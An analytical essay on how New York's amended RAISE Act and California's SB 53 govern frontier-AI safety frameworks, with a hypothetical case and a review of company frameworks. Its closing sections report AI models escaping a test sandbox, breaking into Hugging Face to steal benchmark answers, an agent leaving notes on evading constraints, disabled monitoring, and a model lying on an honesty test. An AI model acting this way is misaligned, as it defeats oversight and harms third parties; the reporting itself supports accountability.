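The legislature carried out the agreement with S8828, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Section 1421 of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* covers almost the same ten subjects but requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them. The governance item, numbered (9) in SB 53 and (i) in S8828, has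 the same wording in both: "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

Most of the surrounding clauses match too, as the table shows.

| | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Write, implement, comply with and publish a framework | Same |
| Level of description | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject |
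| Governance item | Practices "to ensure implementation of these processes" | Same |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | One of the ten subjects | Same |
| Changes to the framework | Published with a justification within 30 days | Same |
| False statements | Banned, except in good faith and reasonable | Same |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the office accepts |
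| Statement of owners and contacts | None | Required |
| Internal channel for staff reports | Required | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

Lawyers have paid little attention to the new wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* concludes that the two states "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks". Cooley describes the framework requirements as copied from California. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary doesn't contain the word "detail".

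A company with a thorough framework might indeed have nothing to add, but "identical" is probably wrong if the framework is vague. New York's legislators copied nearly everything in this part of SB 53 but deliberately changed a few words, and a court would probably ask why. According to City & State New York, the sponsors wanted companies to explain more. They restored something close to the words "in specific detail", which California's legislators had cut from SB 53.

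The change from "approaches" to "handles" matters less than the addition of "in detail", but it also calls for a more specific description. A company can describe how it approaches a problem by stating principles, but to describe how it handles the problem, it has to say something about what its people do.

Suppose a framework has one sentence on governance: "Senior leaders oversee our safety processes and review them regularly." A company could plausibly argue in California that this describes its approach, but New York's attorney general could ask which leaders, how often they meet, and how they find out that a team has skipped a test. A framework that answers none of these questions describes almost nothing in detail, so the attorney general could sue for failure to publish "a compliant document".

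A more detailed version might name a safety committee, list its members' jobs, require it to confirm before each release that every planned test is finished, and send disagreements to the chief executive. Outsiders would learn much more from this. But a company could violate it more easily, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely under SB 53. New York's requirement to describe governance in detail discourages such vagueness.

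The wording may have its largest effect on item (d), which covers how a company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The law does not explicitly require the company to say who conducts the review or what happens if the reviewers are not satisfied, but a detailed account would be hard to write without indicating both.

The law is also limited because, as in California, a company can comply by describing a bad governance arrangement and can redact trade secrets. The law does not define "detail", so companies will have to judge for themselves how much is enough until the office issues a rule or a court decides a case.

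RAISE as passed would have guaranteed that a senior person was responsible for compliance, at least on paper, but a company could have met that requirement by giving a job title without describing its committees or approvals. The amended text might produce such a description, but it does not guarantee that anyone is responsible. If nobody is, an honest and detailed description should make this fairly obvious, but a reader would still have to notice the gap, and the gap would not break the law.

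New York's wording could also affect enforcement in California. A company will probably prefer to publish one framework for both states, and from January 2027 that framework has to meet New York's standard. If it contains a precise promise about committee review, breaking that promise would also violate SB 53, even though California doesn't require such precision. A company could avoid this by publishing a separate supplement for New York, but it would then have to explain why Californians were getting a vaguer version.

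### The disclosure statement and its three contacts

Section 1428 of the amended act has no counterpart in California. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or any material information changes. It must also pay a share of the office's costs.

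The statement must give the company's business names, its main address and the addresses of its New York offices. A company that is privately held, or has a privately held ultimate parent, must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it and certain people who did in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the company must list only owners with 50 percent or more. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

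Information about owners is loosely relevant to governance, because owners can often replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive. It could help the office see that a developer has new owners or that an investor has a large stake in two competing laboratories, but it does not show who approves a release. Because the two thresholds differ, the office will also learn much more about the investors in a private startup than about those in a developer owned by a public company.

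The company must also name a point of contact, a secondary contact and a tertiary contact. The act makes the point of contact "responsible" for "receiving inquiries" from the office or other government bodies, so this requirement does not bring back the designated senior personnel.

As passed, RAISE would have required a responsible officer to ensure that the company complied with the law, but a contact only has to be reachable. The contact does not need to be senior, know anything about the company's models or work on safety, and could be a junior lawyer or perhaps an outside law firm. If the office asked why a model had gone on sale without a promised review, the contact would only have to receive the question. The act does not require the contact to find out the answer, and it gives the contact no authority to make anyone hold the review. The public would not know whom to ask, because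 the office may not publish the contact details.

The contacts may still be useful. An official who learns outside office hours that someone has stolen a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) needs someone to call more than a description of a committee, which is probably why the act requires three telephone numbers.

After notice and a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, on a company that fails to file the statement or to correct false information in it. The act allows other penalties as well, and a court might enforce the rule that a company cannot operate a model in New York without a statement on file.

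### What the office can add

Section 1429 authorizes the office to adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". The office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include reporting what happened after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that SB 53 gives no comparable power to the California agency that administers it. The firm also notes that the Department of Financial Services has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

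This power could make the words "in detail" much more important. The office could adopt a rule that a detailed account of governance must identify, by job title, who reviews the risk assessments, who can stop a release and who can overrule that person. The rule would stay close to the statute because it would only explain a duty the legislature had already imposed.

The office could probably also require each company to name the executive responsible for its framework, or to state that it has no such executive, since this would count as a reporting or publication requirement. Section 1428 also says that the disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which suggests that the office could add the question to that form. The public might not see the answers, however, because the act requires the office to publish a list of the companies that have filed, but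 does not require it to publish the statements themselves.

It would be harder for the office to require a company to have a responsible executive. That would regulate the company's structure, and the examples in section 1429 all concern information. A company could also make a strong argument that the office cannot restore this duty by rule, because the legislature repealed it in March 2026. In practice the difference might be small, because few large companies would want to publish a statement that nobody is in charge of following their safety framework.

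Even the narrower power is in some doubt, because the section lets the office "consider" new reporting requirements without expressly letting it impose them. The general authority to adopt rules probably fills the gap, and Morrison Foerster reads the section as allowing the office to impose such requirements. A company that disliked a new rule might still argue in court that the office had no power to impose it.

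The office can make rules, but nothing in the act lets it inspect a company's records, interview staff or demand the unredacted framework. It will receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, which it can pass to the attorney general. From 2028 it must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, and it can recommend changes to the law. It could suggest restoring the senior-personnel duty if companies' descriptions turn out to be poor.

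The attorney general is still responsible for suing companies that break their frameworks. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one, a tenth of the amounts in RAISE as passed. If a company skipped a promised committee review before three releases, and a court treated each release as a separate violation, it could owe up to $7 million in New York, compared with $3 million in California. The act is unclear on whether a violation counts as "subsequent" only after a court has found an earlier one. If it does, the New York maximum for all three might also be $3 million.

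The amended penalty section, like SB 53 but unlike RAISE as passed, does not mention injunctions. However, the amended text covers lapses after deployment more clearly. RAISE as passed required a developer to implement its protocol before deploying a model, and a company might have argued that this duty did not cover a lapse months later. The amended text requires the developer to "comply with" its framework and makes any failure to do so grounds for a penalty.

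These requirements depend on the law surviving. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks both states' laws could be prime targets under the executive order, and the White House's later National Policy Framework for AI calls on Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development. Cooley advises companies that both laws stand until Congress or a court acts. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, a limit that RAISE as passed also contained. MultiState suggests this limit could help defend the act against a claim that New York is regulating business in other states, which the Constitution restricts.

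### Staff who report problems

Neither version of RAISE that Hochul signed contains whistleblower clauses. The March 2025 version would have protected employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. An employee who suffered retaliation could have received up to $10,000 per violation. Bores's office told MultiState that it had dropped the section because New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct.

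That may be a good answer on retaliation, but no version of RAISE, including the March one, required an anonymous internal channel like the one in SB 53. New York's law therefore doesn't guarantee a test engineer any way to get a warning to the board.

Most of the large developers are in California and have to run the channel anyway. An engineer in a company's New York office may be able to use it, but it is less clear that California's Labor Code would protect them. New York's new office must also set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, and employees can use it too. But the act defines those incidents narrowly, mostly as events that have already hurt someone, and it lets the office decide whether to review public reports. An employee who knew only that the company had released a model without the promised committee review would have no critical safety incident to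 report.

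## One company tested against the four texts

An invented company helps show how the four texts differ. It has annual revenue of $2 billion, and it trained its newest model with 3 × 10^26 operations at a computing cost of $200 million. These figures exceed the thresholds in all four texts, and the company sells the model in both California and New York. Its published safety document says that a safety committee reviews every release. The document names no senior person as responsible for compliance, and nobody holds such a post. The chief executive, worried about a competitor, launched the model without the committee's review, and the model has harmed nobody.

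This section assumes that each text is in force and that the company has met its other duties. Under each text, the attorney general would bring any lawsuit. No court has interpreted these clauses, so the answers below are readings of the wording that a judge might reject.

### The skipped committee

Under SB 1047, both failures are breaches, since the company neither designated senior personnel nor implemented its protocol as written. It might defend itself on timing, because the bill lists both duties among those due "before beginning to initially train" a model, and this review was due much later. That defense looks weak because the same list includes reviewing the protocol annually and publishing later changes, which no company could finish before training starts.

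The attorney general could ask a court to order the company to appoint someone and hold the review. The 10 percent penalty, which would be $20 million, would apply only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. A missed review doesn't prove either. If later tests found that the model gave expert help with a pathogen, the attorney general could argue that launching it without the review had created such a threat. That argument would be harder to make about the failure to appoint someone.

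Under RAISE as passed, the company would face a larger potential penalty for not designating an officer, because without a designation it has no valid protocol. The attorney general could seek an injunction and up to $10 million. The skipped review is less clearly a violation. RAISE requires a developer to "implement" its protocol but does not add "as written," so the company could claim that setting up the committee was enough. A court would more likely find that a company that promised to review every release and skipped one has not implemented its protocol.

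The attorney general might have trouble winning on both points, though. If the document is not a valid protocol, the company arguably had nothing to implement. If it is valid, the missing officer is not a defect. A court might therefore find only one violation, and a second could cost the company up to $30 million.

The document probably covers internal governance, because a committee that reviews releases is an internal governance practice and SB 53 does not require a senior person to be in charge. Skipping the committee clearly breaches the duty to comply with the framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company admits in the new model's transparency report that the committee did not meet, the attorney general has the evidence. If the company claims that the committee did meet, it has made a false statement and could owe another $1 million. If the company doesn't mention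 the committee, it could argue that the law requires it to report only the steps it took to fulfill the framework, not the ones it skipped, although the attorney general might call the omission misleading.

The result under RAISE as amended is nearly the same. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, sets a higher maximum penalty for later violations. If the company skipped a review and then published a false transparency report, it could owe up to $4 million if a court counted the false report as the later violation. New York's attorney general could also argue that one sentence about a committee does not describe governance "in detail."

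| Text | Is the missing officer a breach? | Is the skipped review a breach? | Maximum penalty on these facts | Injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | None; $20 million for a first violation with harm or an imminent threat | Available for both |
| RAISE as passed | Yes, because the protocol is defective | Probably | $10 million for a first violation | Available |
| SB 53 | No | Yes | $1 million | Not mentioned |
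| RAISE as amended | No | Yes | $1 million for a first violation | Not mentioned |

The company takes in $1 million in less than five hours. It might owe more if a court counted several violations, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still legally unclear what counts under SB 53 as a violation of a company's own framework.

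### The same company with a vaguer document

In a variation that changes one fact, the document does not mention the committee and says only that "leadership considers safety before each release." The committee still exists, and the chief executive still skips it.

Under SB 1047, the vague sentence would breach the rule that requirements be checkable, because nobody outside the company could tell whether its leaders had "considered" safety. The attorney general could ask a court to order the company to rewrite the document as well as appoint an officer.

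RAISE as passed had no such rule for governance and required detail only about testing. The company would probably be liable for not naming an officer, but not for skipping the committee. It could fix the omission by adding one line that names an executive.

Under SB 53, the company does not breach its framework by skipping a committee review, because the vague framework never promised one. The company behaved as it did in the first version of the case, but it is legally safer because it told the public less.

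California's attorney general could still argue that the company had failed to publish "a compliant document." The law does not define that phrase, which might require only some text on each of the ten subjects or might require text that describes what the company actually does. The California Legislature gave some support to the stricter reading by directing courts to construe the act liberally and by calling for "standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings. "Considering safety" also does not seem to be a practice that ensures anything. But the company's lawyers would certainly point out that legislators deleted the words "in specific detail" from the bill. The attorney general might win against a sentence this empty, but would probably lose against a slightly fuller one, such as "senior leaders review safety results before each release."

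If the committee has a written charter, the attorney general could argue more boldly that the charter is part of the framework, which is defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols," and that the company broke the law by neither publishing nor following it. The company would answer that the framework is the document it wrote and published for this purpose. That answer seems stronger, since under the attorney general's reading any internal memo on safety procedure could become part of the framework.

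The ban on false statements helps little here, because "Leadership considers safety" is true even if the chief executive thought about safety only briefly in the launch meeting. The ban would matter more if the company made a more specific claim, such as telling a journalist that a rigorous review precedes every launch. RAISE as passed also banned knowingly making misleading omissions, which might have covered a failure to disclose that the company had skipped its committee. SB 53 and RAISE as amended do not mention omissions, but they ban careless false statements as well as knowing ones.

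The words "in detail" make the largest difference. Because of them, New York's attorney general would have a good case under RAISE as amended against such a bare sentence. Once the company added a few sentences about who reviews what, it would have to follow them.

A real dispute over unclear wording arose a few weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its framework. The model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the company as "activating the associated safeguards." The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behavior that the framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied any violation, called the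 framework's wording "ambiguous," and said it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in this model. Critics thought the wording was clear. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI's framework was at least specific enough for outsiders to allege a particular breach, unlike the invented company's vaguer document.

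### Flexibility

Supporters of disclosure expect investors, customers and the public to punish companies that manage risk badly, so the state does not have to decide what good management looks like. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026), a critical commentary, traces the idea to securities, environmental and consumer law.

The policy analyst Dean Ball considers that arguably a strength. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Ball thinks that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay, criticizes much of the bill but prefers it to SB 1047, whose rules on companies' conduct it calls vague and impossible to comply with.

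Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, replies that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but neither should the companies subject to them. In American accounting, an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board, but no equivalent exists for AI.

The argument from rapid change is weaker for governance than for tests and safeguards, and some figures now support that. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria. They calculated that a company adopting the best practice any of the twelve had committed to on each criterion would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on analyzing and evaluating risks. The actual median score on governance was 20 percent. One explanation they offer is that companies can copy governance from older industries, while analyzing AI risks may need methods that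 researchers are still developing.

Governance requirements can also be opposed on grounds of cost. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go beyond reporting and require companies to monitor new models during development, a month after two of its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said that new teams, internal policies and review committees slow development, and that such costs could protect established companies from smaller rivals. He conceded that the protections might be needed anyway. The objection has some force against continuous monitoring, but much less against asking a company with $2 billion in revenue to put an existing executive in charge of compliance.

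### Comparison between companies

Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company publishes a commitment, its competitors have more trouble dismissing the same measure as impractical. They also cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. If a competitor's document named a safety officer, a journalist could ask the invented company why it had none.

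That question would apply to most of the industry, where the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Years of voluntary disclosure had made this gap visible without closing it.

Comparison also has limits. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so the invented company would have received the same score before and after its chief executive skipped the committee. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, and the researchers warn that this could let companies' standards weaken together.

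Stanford Law School is skeptical for broader reasons, noting that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure can be insufficient, though banks or diets might have been worse without it.

### Promises a company writes for itself

SB 53 binds a company to what it has published, which a nutrition label does not do. Transformer contrasted this with voluntary commitments, which some companies seemed to ignore. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues against copying the law nationally but accepts that companies are now legally accountable for their own commitments. In the first version of the invented case, the company has obligations to California only because the law holds it to those commitments.

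The group objects that the commitments can be worthless. It argues that a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks, though the law's definition of a framework makes such a blunt announcement risky. It also points out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides evidence that companies do weaken their policies. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu also checked whether each company's own account of a revision disclosed what had changed. The accounts did not fully identify 64 percent of the material changes, and did not mention 30 percent even in general terms. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the documents independently,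 so the exact figures deserve some caution. The study also includes revisions from before SB 53 took effect.

The hypothetical company could replace its sentence about the committee with the one about leadership and justify the change, as both states require, by writing that it had "streamlined decision-making." Readers might not notice that the committee was gone unless they compared the two versions. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change, so this company would have to state that it no longer promises a committee review. It could still withdraw the promise, but critics would know that it had done so and could object.

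### Boilerplate

Brookings asks whether companies' transparency reports will "drift toward boilerplate." In the invented case, the company that wrote the more informative document is the one that owes a penalty, which suggests one reason they might. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a thinner document for SB 53 and kept its detailed commitments in a separate voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" applied to decisions as serious as pausing development, often with no indication of who made the final decision.

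Scholars have made similar complaints about other disclosure rules. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which concerns training data, cites work arguing that such rules can be easy to adopt without giving consumers protection they can use. *More on SB 53* argues that legal caution will have the same effect inside companies, because sharing staff reports with directors every quarter creates a paper trail for plaintiffs' lawyers and companies will protect themselves by practicing "box‑checking governance."

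One remedy is to ask more precise questions. A company can answer a general question about governance vaguely, but if it is asked who can stop a release, it has to name a role or admit that nobody can. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of what developers should disclose about models they use internally, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The list is intended for public documents and for the private reports that SB 53 and RAISE require.

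Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants outside verification and minimum standards. Gallagher explains that verification alone would not be enough because an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding document will probably pass it. SB 1047 dealt with this by combining its audit with a rule that a protocol's requirements be objective. Without that rule, an auditor at the invented company could confirm only that its leadership had considered safety.

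## What companies have published about their governance

Google and OpenAI have both published safety frameworks since SB 53 took effect, but neither framework identifies who in the company can stop a release. OpenAI partly answers this in an older policy, which it keeps separate from the framework it wrote for the law. Anthropic also has two documents. For both companies, a reader has to work out which document contains the legal commitments.

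### Which document is the legal one

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It posted a Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers four kinds of catastrophic risk, a tiered system for evaluating models, mitigations, the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. The announcement does not mention who makes decisions. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law's requirements.

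OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The document serves as the company's frontier AI framework in California and as a public summary for the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework, which it uses partly for practices that go beyond legal requirements.

The Preparedness Framework's legal status seems to have changed as a result. In February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the framework, Nolan reported that its commitments were legally binding under California law. OpenAI's reported defense concerned the framework's wording, not whether it was binding. By July, Nolan (2026) called the framework a voluntary commitment in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*.

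Google appears to use one document for both purposes, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Document for SB 53 | Published | Separate safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 19, 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.1 of April 2, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 of April 2025 |
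| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (apparently) | April 17, 2026 | None |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But for Anthropic and OpenAI, it lists the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework, so someone who uses a list like this to compare companies may be comparing promises that the law does not enforce.

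Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping two documents. OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on a compute threshold. A company that can face a $1 million penalty for departing from its framework might also delete its more ambitious promises if it had no second document to put them in.

Gallagher objects that separating the two policies leaves nobody able to enforce the detailed one, while the enforceable one is vague. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's legal document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, calls the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to copy it.

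A company that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy could still owe a penalty under SB 53's ban on false statements. But skipping a step that only the voluntary policy promises would not in itself be a violation, which is a large exception in a law that was supposed to make companies keep their existing promises.

### Who decides on a release

Google's governance section is three sentences long. Google writes that it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" and that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization." It also mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. Google has not told the public what these responsibilities are, though it may well have defined them clearly for its staff. The GovAI reviewer points out that Google does not explain in this section who decides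 what, how staff escalate a concern, whether anyone can stop a release or how the company settles disputes between its teams.

Google's promise is so general that it is hard to break. If a vice president overruled safety reviewers who opposed a release, the company could say it had escalated the matter, as its framework describes.

OpenAI's legal document is longer, but its most precise provisions concern matters other than releases. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU code. Since SB 53 already holds the developer responsible, the California provision adds little beyond the name of a legal entity. OpenAI also makes two commitments for the EU that it does not make for California. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes," and OpenAI will write and carry out a remediation plan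 if it finds that it has not adhered to the framework under the EU code.

OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but it does not say who judges whether they do. A model within those levels "may be approved for continued development and internal use," but OpenAI does not name the approver in that sentence. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, makes recommendations that inform the company's written justification.

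OpenAI is much more specific about who may propose changes to the document. It lists seven people and groups, including the General Counsel, the Chief Compliance Officer and the Head of Preparedness. The legal department oversees the process, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives material updates "for oversight." Although the section is titled "Update and approval process," it does not identify who approves the changes.

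| Question | OpenAI's legal document | Google's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Is a responsible person or role named? | No, only two legal entities | Not in the governance section |
| Who decides on a release? | Not stated; the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | "The appropriate governance function" for small, low-risk releases; otherwise unclear |
| Who can block one? | Not stated | Not stated |
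| What does the board do? | The Irish board oversees risk for the EU; a committee of the foundation's board sees material changes to the framework | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review new versions |
| Do outsiders take part? | They "may" advise on risks and safeguards | They may do so "as needed" |
| Does anyone check compliance internally? | Legal and compliance staff, on an ongoing basis | Google assesses its adherence at least once a year |
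| Who approves exceptions? | No procedure | The governance function can excuse a low-risk release from a full capability assessment |

Google normally tests a new model for dangerous capabilities before its first external release. According to a footnote, it may skip this testing for some releases, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the unnamed governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. This is at least a procedure, and an investigator could ask for the record of the decision.

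OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is clearer than either document in the table. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations," and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. So the group can object to a release, but it needs the leadership's agreement to stop one.

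OpenAI's legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for "additional detail about our deployment governance." If the appendix is part of the legal framework, OpenAI has to follow it or risk a penalty. If it isn't, the legal document has to satisfy SB 53 on its own, including the duty to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model. The document gives little detail about that review, but a court might accept it because SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject.

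Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a chapter on governance, and its chapter on risk reports covers how the company selects external reviewers and what access they get. Anthropic commits to seeking outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions, and the GovAI reviewer recommends this commitment as a model for Google. But the policy's opening line describes it as voluntary, so canceling a review would not by itself breach SB 53.

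From January 2027, New York will require a detailed description, which may make vague passages harder to defend. Google's three sentences would be a good test of this. Google could resolve most of the GovAI reviewer's complaints in a paragraph without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth," sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The institute credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits, but urged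 it to reverse changes made in version 3.0 of its policy.

The finding on decision authority agrees with the documents in the table above and with the low governance scores that Stelling and colleagues gave. Their study came out in 2025, before Google added its governance section and OpenAI wrote its legal document, so it can serve as a baseline but cannot show whether SB 53 improved anything. Future scores for "frameworks" should be read carefully, because Anthropic will probably score higher in a study of its voluntary policy than in one that covers only what it is legally bound to do.

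A high score can also reward a company for promises it later breaks, as a case involving xAI suggests.

### Alleged breaches

In August 2025, xAI published a framework that set an unusually clear limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher responds that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. The release could not have violated SB 53, which had not yet taken effect.

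Anyone could check this allegation by comparing the model's score with the number in xAI's published framework. But neither shows who at xAI decided that coding models were exempt, or whether anyone objected.

The allegation against Google is harder to judge. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework at the time, Google promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the company added that it had done more safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document, which led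 Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

If Gallagher is right, people were using an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Google may still have kept its promise to evaluate if the additional tests mentioned in its second answer were the ones its framework required, but outsiders can't tell without seeing them.

The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, also from February, is the best-documented dispute under SB 53. The central question was whether the model could work independently for long periods, because OpenAI argued that its framework required the safeguards against deceptive behavior only for models that could. Nolan reports that OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier,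 weaker OpenAI model already led the world's rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI had some reason to regard its approach as cautious. In the model's safety report, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. But it also acknowledged in the report (on page 29, according to Gallagher) that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. A company that notices such a gap before a release can revise the framework first and publish its reasons. Instead, OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the safety report, so the people who wanted to release the model also interpreted the rule. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such questions before a release.

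The dispute resumed in July, when two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped an internal test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that a model that had operated independently over a weekend clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

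Johnston and others also argued that the models had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework reserves this level for models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level. Johnston conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough to qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but said it was conducting a review with external advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

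OpenAI's promise to halt lasts only until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, that means only until it has written them down. A stricter passage of the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development.

It is also doubtful that either promise was legally binding by then. OpenAI's legal document defines its highest cybersecurity tier in nearly the same words as the Critical level, but does not commit OpenAI to halting development when a model reaches that tier. The document applies to internal models only "in some cases," for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A model that escapes from a test environment seems to be such a case, but the document commits OpenAI to little in response.

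The legal document may come closest to a relevant promise in a sentence on security: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This means that OpenAI runs its models in closed environments with limited routes to the outside. The models in July broke out of such an environment. OpenAI could say that it had the control it described and that the control failed, which is not obviously a breach. To argue otherwise, an attorney general would need to know how the company had set up and monitored that environment.

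State officials questioned OpenAI, though not only under SB 53. In a letter of August 4 published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026), a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mentions consumer protection and data privacy statutes. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

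The letter quotes accounts of problems before the break-in. An AI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints. In earlier tests, someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems. Staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several fast evaluations running at once. If these accounts are accurate, they describe failures that good internal governance should catch, and readers could not have learned of them from OpenAI's frameworks.

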